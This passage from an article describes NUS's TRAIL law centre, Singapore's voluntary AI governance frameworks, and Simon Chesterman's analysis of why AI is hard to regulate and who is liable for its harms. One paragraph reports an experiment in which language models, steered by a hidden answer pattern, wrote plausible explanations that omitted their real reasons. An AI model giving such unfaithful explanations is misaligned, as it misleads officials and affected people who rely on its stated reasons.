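# TRAIL, the National University of Singapore's centre on AI and the law, and Simon Chesterman's work on regulating AI

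## What TRAIL is and how it connects to Singapore's AI policy

The Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and the Law (TRAIL) is a research unit of the Faculty of Law at the National University of Singapore (NUS) that opened in December 2019. Its members, mostly law professors with a few computer scientists, write about how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI), data and robotics, and about what happens when courts and lawyers use these tools. Its best-known writer on AI regulation is Simon Chesterman, an international lawyer and the author of *We, the Robots?* (2021), a book on the difficulty of controlling AI through law. Chesterman belongs to the centre but does not direct it, and he publishes under his own name.

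Singapore's government has guided AI companies largely through voluntary frameworks. There is little public evidence that TRAIL helps write the country's AI policy, though two people at the centre, including Chesterman, also hold posts in the national AI programme, and officials often appear at the centre's events.

### Purpose and people

Edwin Tong, then Senior Minister of State for Law and Health, launched TRAIL on 5 December 2019 at a conference of Asian privacy scholars. NUS (2019) presented it as an aspiring international think-tank that would bring lawyers and non-lawyers together. An early TRAIL brochure, *Artificial Intelligence & Technology* (2020), gives the centre two aims: to inform debate through research on the legal, ethical and policy questions that AI, data analytics and robotics raise, and to work with research centres elsewhere, including on "possible guidelines, standards,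 and solutions" for key industries. So the centre took some interest in rule-making from the start, although this wording committed it to little.

Before its launch, TRAIL had signed cooperation agreements with two centres at Melbourne Law School and one at the University of Hong Kong, and had held its first seminar in August 2019. George Williams, dean of law at the University of New South Wales, spoke at the seminar about how automated government decisions affect the rule of law, with examples including bail, sentencing and tax assessment.

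The founding director was Daniel Seng, an associate professor of law who also builds robots, one of which, CLAIR, took part in the launch ceremony. His two deputies were David Tan from the law faculty and Chang Ee-Chien from the School of Computing. Some of the early work also combined law and computing. Seng and the computer scientist Reza Shokri wrote a paper on federated learning, a way of training a model on many people's data without pooling the raw data. Google and Singapore's privacy regulator had backed the technique. Seng and Shokri argued that attackers can still extract personal information from the trained models, and that the technique is no substitute for strong data protection law.

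By the time of TRAIL's *Year in Review 2024* (2024), Seng and David Tan were co-directors, with Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems, as deputy director. Seng stepped down in 2025 to run the faculty's graduate programmes in intellectual property and technology law, and remains an academic fellow. TRAIL's *Year in Review 2025* (2025) lists Tan Cheng Han, David Tan and Ernest Lim as co-directors. All three are law professors, and Hahn is the only member of the executive committee from computing. The two new co-directors, Tan Cheng Han and Lim, were among the centre's first academic fellows.

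TRAIL's academic fellows are scholars, at NUS or elsewhere, who are affiliated with the centre and publish under their own names. TRAIL had 12 at the start and 23 by the end of 2025, several of them at universities in Hong Kong and farther away.

Chesterman has been a fellow of TRAIL since its launch, when OpenGov Asia counted him among the original 12. At the time he was also dean of the law faculty, which houses the centre, a post he held from 2012 to 2022. TRAIL's lists of its people from 2020, 2024 and 2025 all include him as a fellow, but never as a member of the executive committee. According to the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Simon Chesterman*, he is now David Marshall Professor and Vice Provost (Educational Innovation) at NUS, founding dean of NUS College, editor of the *Asian Journal of International Law*, and Senior Director of AI Governance at AI Singapore, the national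 AI programme.

### What the centre produces

TRAIL's first flagship project was a special issue of the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal* on law and technology, published in April 2021 with Seng as guest editor. According to TRAIL's *Year in Review 2020* (2020), the issue drew 21 proposals and included 12 papers, eight of them by the centre's own leaders, fellows and staff. The other four came from Stanford, Drexel, Tallinn and Sichuan. Chesterman contributed to the opening part, on what to regulate and how. Other papers dealt with cryptocurrency, employee privacy, electronic evidence and the use of AI in judging. Because most of the papers came from within TRAIL, the issue is better read as a showcase of the centre's people than as a survey of the field.

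The special issue also supplied the material for the Seminars on Law and Technology (SLATE), which TRAIL planned with the Singapore Academy of Law, a body that serves the legal profession. The seminars began on Zoom during the pandemic, and the eighth was held in September 2025. Each has one speaker, one problem and a discussion.

Anthony Niblett of the University of Toronto gave the seventh, on courts that use AI to work through a backlog of civil cases. Niblett saw no real difficulty when such a system estimates a fact, because there is a right answer. When it estimates whether a defendant is legally liable, by comparing the case with past decisions, it is much less clear what the number means. If the system gives a 70 per cent chance of liability, somebody still has to decide how to turn that probability into a judgment.

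At the eighth seminar, Stephen Mason, a visiting professor at NUS, argued against the presumption in English law that computers work reliably. One of his examples was the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to wrongful prosecutions. Mason proposed that the parties first agree on the undisputed facts, then contest the rest using technical disclosure and expert evaluation. TRAIL hosted the speakers but took no position on their views.

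The conferences are bigger and cover a wider range of topics. The 2019 privacy conference drew about 100 people, and later ones covered Asian copyright law (2022), the metaverse (2023) and air and space law (2024). In August 2025, the centre and a sister centre at the faculty hosted a conference on intellectual property and technology with the law schools of Columbia, Oxford and Tsinghua. Daren Tang, head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, gave the keynote.

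TRAIL plans to hold a two-day conference on AI governance and liability, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence*, at the law faculty on 10 and 11 December 2026. The co-organisers are at Columbia, Oxford, Pennsylvania, Toronto, Tsinghua and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. TRAIL's *Call for Papers* lists subjects including the liability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), AI companions and vulnerable users, control over computing power, deepfakes, and the moral status of AI models. TRAIL's *Accepted Papers* (2026) listed 27 titles by September. Some are about liability, such as Nancy Kim's paper on the standard-form terms that govern AI agents. Others cover subjects well beyond liability, including AI's impact on nonhuman animals and whether AI agents can have rights. Only three of the 27 were written or co-written by a current co-director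 or fellow of the centre, a much smaller share than in the 2021 special issue.

The centre also publishes an annual review, which covers the events it runs and lists publications that are its fellows' own work. Some of these publications have little to do with technology, such as an article on the rights of minority shareholders in the 2025 list. TRAIL's *Year in Review 2023* (2023) had a separate section for working papers, which was gone by 2024. This section doesn't show whether TRAIL ever ran its own working-paper series or only listed its members' drafts. In recent years, its scholarship has appeared mainly in journals and books under individual authors' names.

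### Money and sponsors

TRAIL's 2025 review doesn't include a core budget, and no figure seems to be public. At the end of the first year, the executive committee thanked the law faculty's deanery, which Chesterman then headed, for its "continued support". In July 2026, NUS Law advertised a one-year research post at the centre, possibly renewable for a second year, with a fixed package of $81,600 (*Postdoctoral Fellow*, 2026). The postholder can apply to TRAIL for research and conference money. The centre is also paying for three hotel nights for one author of each paper at the December conference. TRAIL therefore has funds of its own, but their size and origin are unclear.

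The sponsors of the centre's events are easier to identify. Two law firms, King & Wood Mallesons and Rajah & Tann Asia, supported the 2024 space law conference. Google, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the law firm Baker McKenzie were the presenting sponsors of the 2025 intellectual property conference. ServiceSetu's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on an outside listings site, lists Google as presenting sponsor of an event in December 2026. The table of contents of the 2023 review also includes an item on a Meta research fund for virtual and augmented reality, but the heading alone does not prove that the centre received money from the fund.

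Sponsorship of this kind is common in law schools, but here companies are helping to pay for discussion of questions in which they have a direct stake. The 2025 programme covered whether it is legal to train large language models on copyrighted works, and Google and ByteDance both build such models. The 2026 conference is about who should be held responsible for the harm that AI products cause.

Nothing on the public record suggests that a sponsor chose a speaker or softened a paper. The more realistic worry is that a centre hoping for the same sponsor next year may keep work that could offend it off the programme. An outsider cannot test this without knowing the terms of the sponsorship, and TRAIL's 2025 review, December conference page and call for papers contain no rule on the sponsors' role. Peer review gives some protection, since the best papers may go to the *Singapore Journal of Legal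 Studies*, where referees judge them, but referees have no say over who speaks. Fellows also feel free to criticise the industry harshly, which is some reassurance. In 2025, for example, Daryl Lim published an article comparing generative AI's use of human work to colonial extraction. A short published statement that sponsors have no part in selecting papers would be more reassuring than any of this, and would take the centre very little effort.

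### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

The policy that TRAIL might hope to influence is largely soft law, meaning guidance and frameworks that a government asks organisations to follow but that are not legally binding. The central text is the Model AI Governance Framework, which the Personal Data Protection Commission published for public comment on 23 January 2019 (LawTech.Asia, 2019). The commission is Singapore's privacy regulator and works within the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the digital and media industries. An updated version of the framework followed in 2020.

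Those versions dealt with what is now called traditional AI, systems that classify, predict or recommend. Generative AI, which produces text and images, needed further guidance. IMDA first published a paper on six of its risks in June 2023, then another in October on how to evaluate large language models. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore announces proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), a law firm's note, reports that on 16 January 2024 IMDA and its not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, released a draft framework for generative AI that extended the earlier one. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the final text dates from 20 May 2024 and covers nine dimensions of trustworthy AI, with actions for industry and policymakers.

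A further framework covers agentic AI, meaning systems that plan over many steps, use software tools and act without a human approving each move. It was open to public comment by the spring of 2026. The Box Commons, in its *Public Comment on the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), praised it as the first comprehensive framework of its kind. But the organisation complained that while IMDA's guidelines cover governance and another agency's controls cover cybersecurity, nobody is responsible for independently testing how an agent behaves.

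Soft law appeals to governments because they can write it quickly and revise it whenever the technology changes. The generative AI framework went from draft to final text in about four months. The drawback is that ignoring the framework is not itself illegal. A court might still consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done, but the framework alone gives an injured person no grounds to sue.

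Besides its voluntary frameworks, Singapore has binding statutes that apply to AI through its effects. In a talk to a United Nations forum in December 2024, Seng discussed several of them: the Personal Data Protection Act of 2012, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 and the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023. A company that misuses personal data breaches the first of these whether or not it used a machine-learning model to do so. The Copyright Act of 2021 is also relevant, partly because it contains an exception that lets people copy works for computational analysis. The courts issued their own guidance in 2024, which lets lawyers and people representing themselves use generative AI but leaves them responsible for checking the result.

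At a seminar in March 2025, David Tan asked whether Singapore needs more legislation to deal with what AI systems produce. He answered that copyright law will have to work together with other civil and criminal sanctions. The frameworks set out how a company should build and supervise a system, while most of the statutes attach consequences to particular kinds of harm.

### How close the centre is to government

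The strongest link between TRAIL and national policy is that two people work on both. Chesterman is Senior Director of AI Governance at AI Singapore, and Hahn, TRAIL's deputy director, is Deputy Director of AI Governance there. With Yuting Gao and Valerie Sticher, they published "The Evolution of AI Governance" in 2024, a study of soft law on AI, namely the guides, frameworks and principles that companies and governments issue. In 2026, Chesterman co-hosted and moderated an AI Singapore symposium on how AI assistants affect people's ability to work, learn and choose for themselves, and Hahn spoke at it.

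These connections are real but limited. Chesterman and Hahn hold their posts as individuals, and neither post gives TRAIL a formal role. The frameworks come from IMDA and the privacy commission, not AI Singapore. To show that TRAIL's research shaped the frameworks, someone would need to find that research in the text or an official statement that it was there.

Many officials have also spoken at the centre's events or worked with it on them. At the launch conference, Yeong Zee Kin, a senior official at both IMDA and the privacy commission, gave a keynote that covered the Model Framework. The Intellectual Property Office of Singapore was an institutional partner of the 2025 conference, and its chief executive sat on a panel that David Tan chaired. The Deputy Attorney-General opened the space law conference. Chesterman also appears with officials at other organisations' events. At *AI Governance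 in Singapore*, an event by Concordia AI, a company that works on AI safety, he was on a panel with Vanessa Wilfred, who leads the development of AI governance policy at IMDA.

This probably isn't very significant. Singapore's technology-law community is small, and the same people keep turning up. By 2024 Yeong had become chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, TRAIL's partner in the SLATE seminars, and he joined a careers talk for the centre's students that March. People who meet this often will certainly exchange ideas. But an official who gives a keynote is usually there to explain a policy, and the Model Framework was already public when Yeong spoke about it.

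Formal advice would be better evidence, but there is almost no record of any. The closest example is a commentary that the Supreme Court approached Seng to write after the Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case about cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at a mistaken price. Seng disagreed with the judges on a central point, the treatment of the mistake in contract law, and the courts of Singapore and China later included the commentary in a joint collection of cases. This is a good sign of Seng's standing as a scholar, but the commentary was one person's view of a private law judgment that had already been given.

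In August 2023 the SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance (2023), part of the law school at Singapore Management University, sent the privacy commission a formal written response to its proposed guidelines on personal data in AI systems. The SMU centre began in 2018 with a grant from the National Research Foundation and IMDA, and its stated purposes include supporting Singapore's position in AI governance. TRAIL is not known to have made a submission of this kind. It also could not have contributed to the original Model Framework, which came out more than ten months before TRAIL launched. TRAIL's members may have advised officials in private, and Chesterman and Hahn are well placed to do so through AI Singapore, but such advice would not be on the public record and should be credited to them rather than to TRAIL.

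## Why AI is hard to regulate: speed, autonomy and opacity

Singapore's voluntary frameworks leave much of the control of AI to the companies that build and use it. Chesterman's book is about why governments find it hard to do more. It deals mostly with "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do a particular task a person would normally do, such as driving a car or screening job applications.

In *We, the Robots?*, Chesterman defines regulation as public control of a set of activities, whether through rules, standards, taxes, subsidies or supervised self-regulation. He argues that public control needs states, and that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity mean no state can regulate it alone, so states have to work together. But he adds that China and the United States, which have the most power to set global rules, are among the countries most wary of international law that might limit their economies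 or their independence.

It is almost true by definition that public control has to come from states. The argument therefore depends on the claim that companies' own standards are not enough. Chesterman expects companies to keep setting many of the standards, but thinks these work best when publicly accountable institutions endorse them. In a 2025 interview with APIEx, an organiser of events on expert evidence, he said that a university that had built something like ChatGPT would have needed approval from review boards and ethics panels before letting the public use it, while the companies needed none. He added that some of these companies have bigger budgets than some countries. That strengthens the case for public control, but also raises the question of how many states could exercise it.

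The claim that no state can cope alone is weaker. A stock exchange can halt its own market, and a court can order a company to reveal a formula. A single state fails mainly because systems and data cross borders, which was already a problem with the internet. Roger Brownsword (2022), in a review also called *We the Robots?*, found the book's storyline puzzling because Chesterman holds that existing laws and institutions can deal with most of the challenges, yet also wants new global ones. Both positions can be right if the exceptions are dangerous enough, but then the case for global rules rests on those exceptions and not on AI in general.

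The claim about China and the United States describes the politics of 2021. It was always the most likely to become outdated, because it depends on what governments want, and that can change much faster than the technology's basic qualities. In 2021 Chesterman wrote of "far more limited regulation within China". By March 2022 Darren Grayson Chng, in SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* (2022), observed that China was issuing laws on new technologies faster than other countries. China adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms that year and on generative AI in 2023. American policy has also changed. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The claim may still hold, because a government that regulates AI at home may not accept limits from abroad.

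### Speed

Speed here means how fast computers process and send data, not how fast the technology improves. Chesterman's main case in *Move Fast and Break Things* (2020) is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. US share prices began to collapse at 2:32 that afternoon. Within 15 minutes, the Dow Jones index had lost almost a tenth of its value, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture had fallen from $40 to one cent. Prices then rebounded, recovering half their losses in ninety seconds.

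After a five-month investigation, US regulators concluded that a mutual fund had triggered the crash by selling a large number of futures contracts. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, could not find ordinary buyers, so they sold the contracts to one another. They made more than 27,000 such trades in fourteen seconds.

Exchanges already had circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far. New York's rules would have stopped trading for half an hour after a 10 per cent fall before 2:30 pm, or closed the market after a 20 per cent fall later in the afternoon. The crash came two minutes too late for the first rule and was not deep enough for the second. Regulators then added a pause for any share that moves more than 10 per cent in five minutes, and later lowered the market-wide threshold to 7 per cent. The European Union (EU) requires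 trading firms to disclose how their algorithms work and who controls them, and Germany makes them flag every algorithm-generated order.

Frank Pasquale, in *Law's Acceleration of Finance*, would go further and have regulators eliminate many high-frequency strategies because these do little for sound investment. Chesterman is more cautious. He thinks slowing everything down may be the only way to keep using rules made for humans, but it could destroy much of the value of fast systems.

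The Flash Crash is a weaker example than it first appears. Almost five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with helping to cause it. Sarao had placed about $200 million of fake orders to push prices down, changed them 19,000 times and cancelled them before anyone could accept. His software did what he told it to do, and Chesterman concedes that the algorithms were hardly to blame. The crash still shows that a market can collapse faster than people can intervene, but the culprit was human, and one country's regulators did much of the repair.

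Chesterman gives an example from competition law in which two online shops use software that instantly matches each other's prices. Neither shop gains anything by cutting its price, so both may end up charging more. A law that requires proof of an agreement would be hard to apply, because nobody has agreed to anything. He also describes the prosecution of people who fixed the price of posters on Amazon, which was simpler because humans had planned the scheme.

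### Autonomy

A car with cruise control is automated, holding a speed while the driver remains in charge, whereas an autonomous car makes decisions without the driver. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, Chesterman (2019) uses the death of Elaine Herzberg to show the serious problems that can arise when a car falls between the two. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving. The safety driver was probably watching a singing contest on a screen, and the system had no way to alert her.

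Engineers grade cars from level zero, with no automation, to level five, with no need for a human. At level two the driver must watch the road constantly. At level three the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. The Uber car was in theory a level two vehicle, but its driver behaved as if it were level three. People are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do, which is why several manufacturers plan to skip level three. A car can therefore meet a legal requirement for a "driver" while nobody is really driving. Chesterman thinks the rules on compensation can adapt to this fairly easily. Criminal law is harder to adapt because most traffic offences are aimed at a human driver who deserves blame.

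Some campaigners object that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, could never reliably tell a soldier from a civilian or recognise that an enemy is surrendering. Chesterman treats these as technical problems that engineers may solve. Machines might even follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because many war crimes come from fear, anger or exhaustion.

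The remaining worry is that nobody would face the moral choice of whether to kill, or answer for it afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by nature. Supporters of this argument should admit that if such weapons really did kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and they would have to believe that preserving human responsibility justifies those deaths.

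Chesterman draws on efforts to regulate mercenaries. A 1989 treaty to outlaw them defined a mercenary by the desire for private gain, which is very hard to prove, and few states signed it. The Montreux Document of 2008 instead stressed that states keep their legal obligations when they hire private forces, and that they may not outsource some activities at all. Chesterman would apply the same rule to machines, so that certain functions stay with the state regardless of who or what else could perform them.

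### Opacity

In 2013, Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. The judge cited the score when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had produced it, because its maker treats the formula as a trade secret.

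Loomis appealed and lost. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he had been able to check the answers he gave for the assessment, and that other factors supported the sentence. It also noted that the judge had not known how the score was calculated either. The court required future reports of this kind to carry a written warning about the secrecy of the formula and the limits of its accuracy.

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes three reasons why a system may be opaque. It may be a trade secret, which a court can order the owner to disclose. It may be so complex that only specialists understand it, in which case a court can call experts, as courts have long done. Or it may be naturally opaque, because it learned its method from data and nobody can explain that method in terms a human can follow. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in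 2016, could not explain how it arrived at its strategies.

Loomis's case, the best known in this debate, is about commercial secrecy rather than natural opacity, the only kind of opacity that is really new for the law. The COMPAS score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a person's history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. A judge could understand the equation in an afternoon if the company disclosed it. Lawmakers could therefore fix the secrecy without solving any deep problem about AI.

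Opacity can also do harm in several ways, which Chesterman's article distinguishes. It can hide decisions that are simply bad. Volkswagen wrote code that cheated emissions tests, and lawyers and judges in Canada told researchers that they liked risk scores partly because the scores protected them from blame. Opacity can also hide decisions that the law forbids, such as those based on race. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to have labelled black defendants high risk as white ones. Critics replied that the analysis oversimplified risk assessment, and that statistical tools still tend to beat human judgement, which has biases of its own.

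Opacity can make a decision illegitimate even when the result is correct. Patients will take an effective drug even if nobody knows quite why it works, and regulators accept this if the trials are good. But a court owes a prisoner reasons for its decision. An appeal court looks for mistakes in those reasons and has little to examine without them.

### Three lenses and a welfare claim

From these cases Chesterman draws three "lenses" for looking at a regulatory problem. The practical lens is about how to manage the risks of a useful technology, the moral lens is about whether a machine should perform a certain function at all, and the legitimacy lens is about whether a public body may hand its powers to an algorithm. In response, governments should manage ordinary risks, draw red lines against uses they will not allow, and insist on process legitimacy for public decisions, so that an accountable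 person stands behind the result and can justify how it was reached.

In its "Robodebt" programme, the Australian government used software to calculate how much welfare recipients had been overpaid and to demand the money back. The software contained an incomplete version of some complicated law, and by Chesterman's account about one person in five received a notice by mistake. APIEx reports about 470,000 wrongly issued debts and a settlement of A$1.872 billion, which a court approved in 2021.

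The practical lens looks at how often the system makes mistakes, whom they harm and how quickly someone corrects them. Before sending any letters, the agency could have compared the software's results with a sample of cases that experienced staff had worked out by hand. The moral lens is less useful here because few people think it wrong in itself for a computer to work out a debt, although a government might well draw a red line at cutting off a family's only income before a person has looked at the case.

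Now suppose the agency fixes the errors and the software is right 99 times out of 100. It would pass the practical test and cross no red line, but a claimant could still ask who made the decision and why. An official who can only answer that the computer did has not really used the power parliament gave them. The legitimacy lens covers this problem, which accuracy figures cannot measure, and the Lowy Institute's *Book review* is probably right to call it the most original of the three lenses.

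The lenses help a regulator to ask better questions, but they do not settle which should take priority when two of them conflict. Robodebt, one of the worst failures of automated government, also fits the book's framework poorly. The programme used a computer to apply bad rules to a great many people, but humans had written those rules, so it was neither autonomous in Chesterman's sense nor naturally opaque.

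### Explanation in law

The usual response to opacity is to demand an explanation, but Brownsword notes that a regulator must first decide what has to be transparent, when and to whom.

The law can require an explanation of how a system works in general, or of why it produced a particular result. Since 2016, French law has let people ask how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them, and a later decree requires the answer to include the factors and their weights "in intelligible form". A claimant needs a short answer in ordinary language, while an auditor needs access to the system. A full explanation may expose trade secrets or let people game the system, and a model simple enough to explain may be less accurate than a more complex one.

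An explanation after the event helps only people who know that something has gone wrong, so Chesterman also wants forward-looking measures. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out the likely harms before it uses a system. In an audit, outsiders test the system, for instance by running the same job application twice and changing only the applicant's sex. Algorithms have an advantage over people here, since nobody can rerun a manager's decision. Chesterman also proposes an AI ombudsperson, a public official who, in Brownsword's reading, would deal with whatever gaps other regulators leave.

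The longest argument has been over whether EU law contains a right to explanation. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Some scholars read this as a right to an explanation of the specific decision, while others, including Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argued that no such right existed. A working party of EU data protection authorities leaned towards the narrower view, saying that people should learn about the criteria and the likely consequences but that companies need not disclose the algorithm.

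Chesterman shows that, even on a generous reading, the right left large gaps. It covered only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it did not clearly apply when a person decided with an algorithm's help. It also excluded criminal investigations and prosecutions. Loomis would have failed on both counts, since a human judge sentenced him in a criminal court.

European law has since moved towards the broader view. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian credit check, that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separately gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision with serious effects. This right covers decisions that people make based on a system's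 output, which closes a gap in the GDPR.

The Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim welfare benefits as high-risk. However, its preamble says that the definition of AI should not cover software that only applies rules written by people. A new Robodebt might therefore fall outside the Act, although the people who received its letters would need an explanation as much as those affected by an AI system.

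### Why transparency is not enough

Chesterman supports transparency but thinks people expect too much of it. One reason is that the demands on an explanation conflict. It should be simple enough for an ordinary person to understand and complete enough to be true, without revealing secrets or helping people cheat.

A right to ask for an explanation also depends on people using it. People who don't know that an algorithm rejected them have no reason to complain, and only the most determined of those who do know will pursue it. Chesterman fears that explanation will go the way of consent in privacy law, where people click "I accept" without reading the terms. More than 7,000 customers of the British retailer GameStation did this one April Fool's Day, when the terms included surrendering their immortal souls.

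The most basic reason opacity is hard to regulate is that its harms need different remedies. Bad decisions call for testing, and biased ones for audits. For illegitimate decisions, Chesterman trusts traditional administrative law more than any new right. An official who cannot legally delegate a decision to another person should not be able to delegate it to a machine. If an official has to give reasons and the system makes that impossible, a court can strike the decision down. With naturally opaque systems, society may have to either accept some decisions that nobody can explain or keep machines out of them.

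Language models can write out their reasons in plain English, an apparent remedy for opacity that the 2021 book did not consider, but those reasons may not be the real ones. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then leaned towards "A" on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. An agency that passed on such an explanation would not be telling the claimant how the decision was actually made.

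A judge's written reasons may not reveal how the judge's mind works either. A lawyer for the state of Wisconsin said during Loomis's appeal that a judge's head is "a black box, too". This is a weaker objection to Chesterman's argument, which rests on accountability. A judge has to defend the reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn them. The same text from a model could provide that accountability only if an official checked it against the facts and the law and took responsibility for it.

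The Lowy Institute's reviewer adds that explanations help only people who can understand and question them, and faults the book for neglecting public education. This seems right, particularly for officials who work with these systems every day.

### When to act, and whether AI can help

Regulators also have to decide when to act. Chesterman draws on a dilemma about controlling technology that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

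Governments can regulate as a precaution or wait. A Singapore government committee chose to wait in 2018, when it noted that no country had specific rules on criminal liability for AI and that going first might drive companies away. Chesterman takes this worry seriously, but points out that Facebook built its business on personal data while privacy law was still new, and that Uber grew before there were rules to protect its workers. Ryan Abbott (2022), reviewing *We, the Robots?*, thought that calling regulation premature now looked "Luddite". In 2025, however, Chesterman told APIEx that several countries seemed to have "buyer's remorse" about strict rules, and that Singapore had erred on the side of too few.

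If AI is too fast and complex for human regulators, it may have to do some of the regulating. According to SCL's reviewer, the book describes two ways to do this. Developers can build legal limits into software, and systems can report on their own compliance, including by checking themselves for bias. Nothing else seems able to keep up with high-speed trading or pricing. But using one opaque system to monitor another leaves the public no better informed, and Brownsword warns that the more of this work machines do, the harder it becomes to find a person to hold to account.

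Some Chinese courts have tried software that warns judges when a proposed judgment departs from similar cases. In 2017, a district of Suzhou tested a "one-click" system that drafted both the grounds of decision and the sentence. The warnings could make judges more consistent while leaving the decision to them, but a busy judge may do little more than sign a one-click draft.

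## Liability, legal personality and copyright

An AI system cannot own anything, pay damages or go to prison, so when one injures a person, makes a losing trade or draws a picture, the law has to attribute the result to a human or company. Scholars at TRAIL have written about how to do this for accidents, contracts, crimes and creative work.

### Civil liability

Suppose a driverless taxi in Singapore turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. One company built the car and its software, and another runs the taxi service. In his chapter on responsibility, Chesterman covers five legal tools that could apply, and the cyclist's chances of compensation differ a lot between them.

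Negligence is failing to take reasonable care towards someone you owe a duty of care. The cyclist would have to prove that one of the companies owed her this duty, fell below the standard of a careful company, and so caused an injury it could have foreseen. If the taxi company had skipped a safety update, it would probably have to pay. But if the software misread the road despite thorough testing, perhaps nobody was careless, and she would get nothing. Even if somebody was careless, she would need experts to read the logs and code that prove it.

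Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, even if it was careful. The cyclist would have to prove the defect and show that it caused her injury. A defect is hard to define in a car that crashes less often than human drivers but makes mistakes no human would. New European Union rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They also let a court presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. Singapore has no general statute of this kind, so the cyclist would mostly have to rely on negligence.

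Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Product liability is a limited form of it, but lawmakers could go further and make a taxi company pay for every injury its cars cause. A cyclist would then only have to prove that the taxi hit her and broke her leg. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, cautions that such liability might have no clear limit and that people might take less care if someone else always pays.

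Chesterman thinks that insurance matters more than new theories of liability and that scholars have studied it less. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi would not need to know whether the car's maker or the taxi company had made the mistake. Insurance also gives fleet operators a reason to prevent crashes, because more crashes lead to higher premiums. For cars, insurance is probably the best of the five options, and unfortunately IMDA's group left it out of its paper. General-purpose AI agents would be harder to insure, because they can do almost anything and insurers have little basis for pricing the risk.

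A non-delegable duty is one that you cannot escape by hiring someone else to do the work. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for the carelessness of a contractor who ran a school's swimming lessons. A pupil whose school sent her home in the taxi might therefore be able to sue the school if she could show the taxi company had been careless. The cyclist has no such relationship with anyone, so probably could not make this kind of claim. Chesterman is mainly interested in the idea as a limit on what officials may hand over to machines.

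In 2020, a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law compared negligence, product liability and no-fault compensation for driverless-car accidents. The Ministry of Transport began consulting on a law for autonomous vehicles in May 2026 and aims to bring it to Parliament in 2027.

Liability is harder to assign for AI agents than for cars because more companies are involved. IMDA lists model developers, providers of tools, platforms and finished systems, businesses that deploy the agent, users, and affected third parties. Most of the group thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases. They were less sure what should happen if everyone took proper precautions and the agent still did something unforeseeable. Under negligence, the victim would usually bear the loss. I would rather a business that profits from the agent bore it, at least when the victim is a stranger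 who never agreed to the risk.

Contracts can divide the risk in advance, but they do not normally bind or protect third parties, and consumers usually have to accept the company's terms. Nancy Kim, from outside TRAIL, writes about such terms in her paper for the centre's December conference.

*The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, which TRAIL helped to launch in September 2024, covers this whole area. TRAIL's Ernest Lim edited it with Phillip Morgan. Its contributors, who include computer scientists as well as lawyers, examine whether existing private law needs reform to deal with AI. Speakers at the launch included Tan Cheng Han on agency law, Jeannie Paterson of Melbourne Law School on consumer law, and Kelvin Low on property and personhood.

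### When algorithms make contracts

Singapore's best-known case on automated contracts involved Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made these offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders, and over the next six days the exchange ran low on offers to sell ether for bitcoin.

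B2C2, another market-maker, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. The software needed a price even when it could find no suitable orders, so Boonen had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

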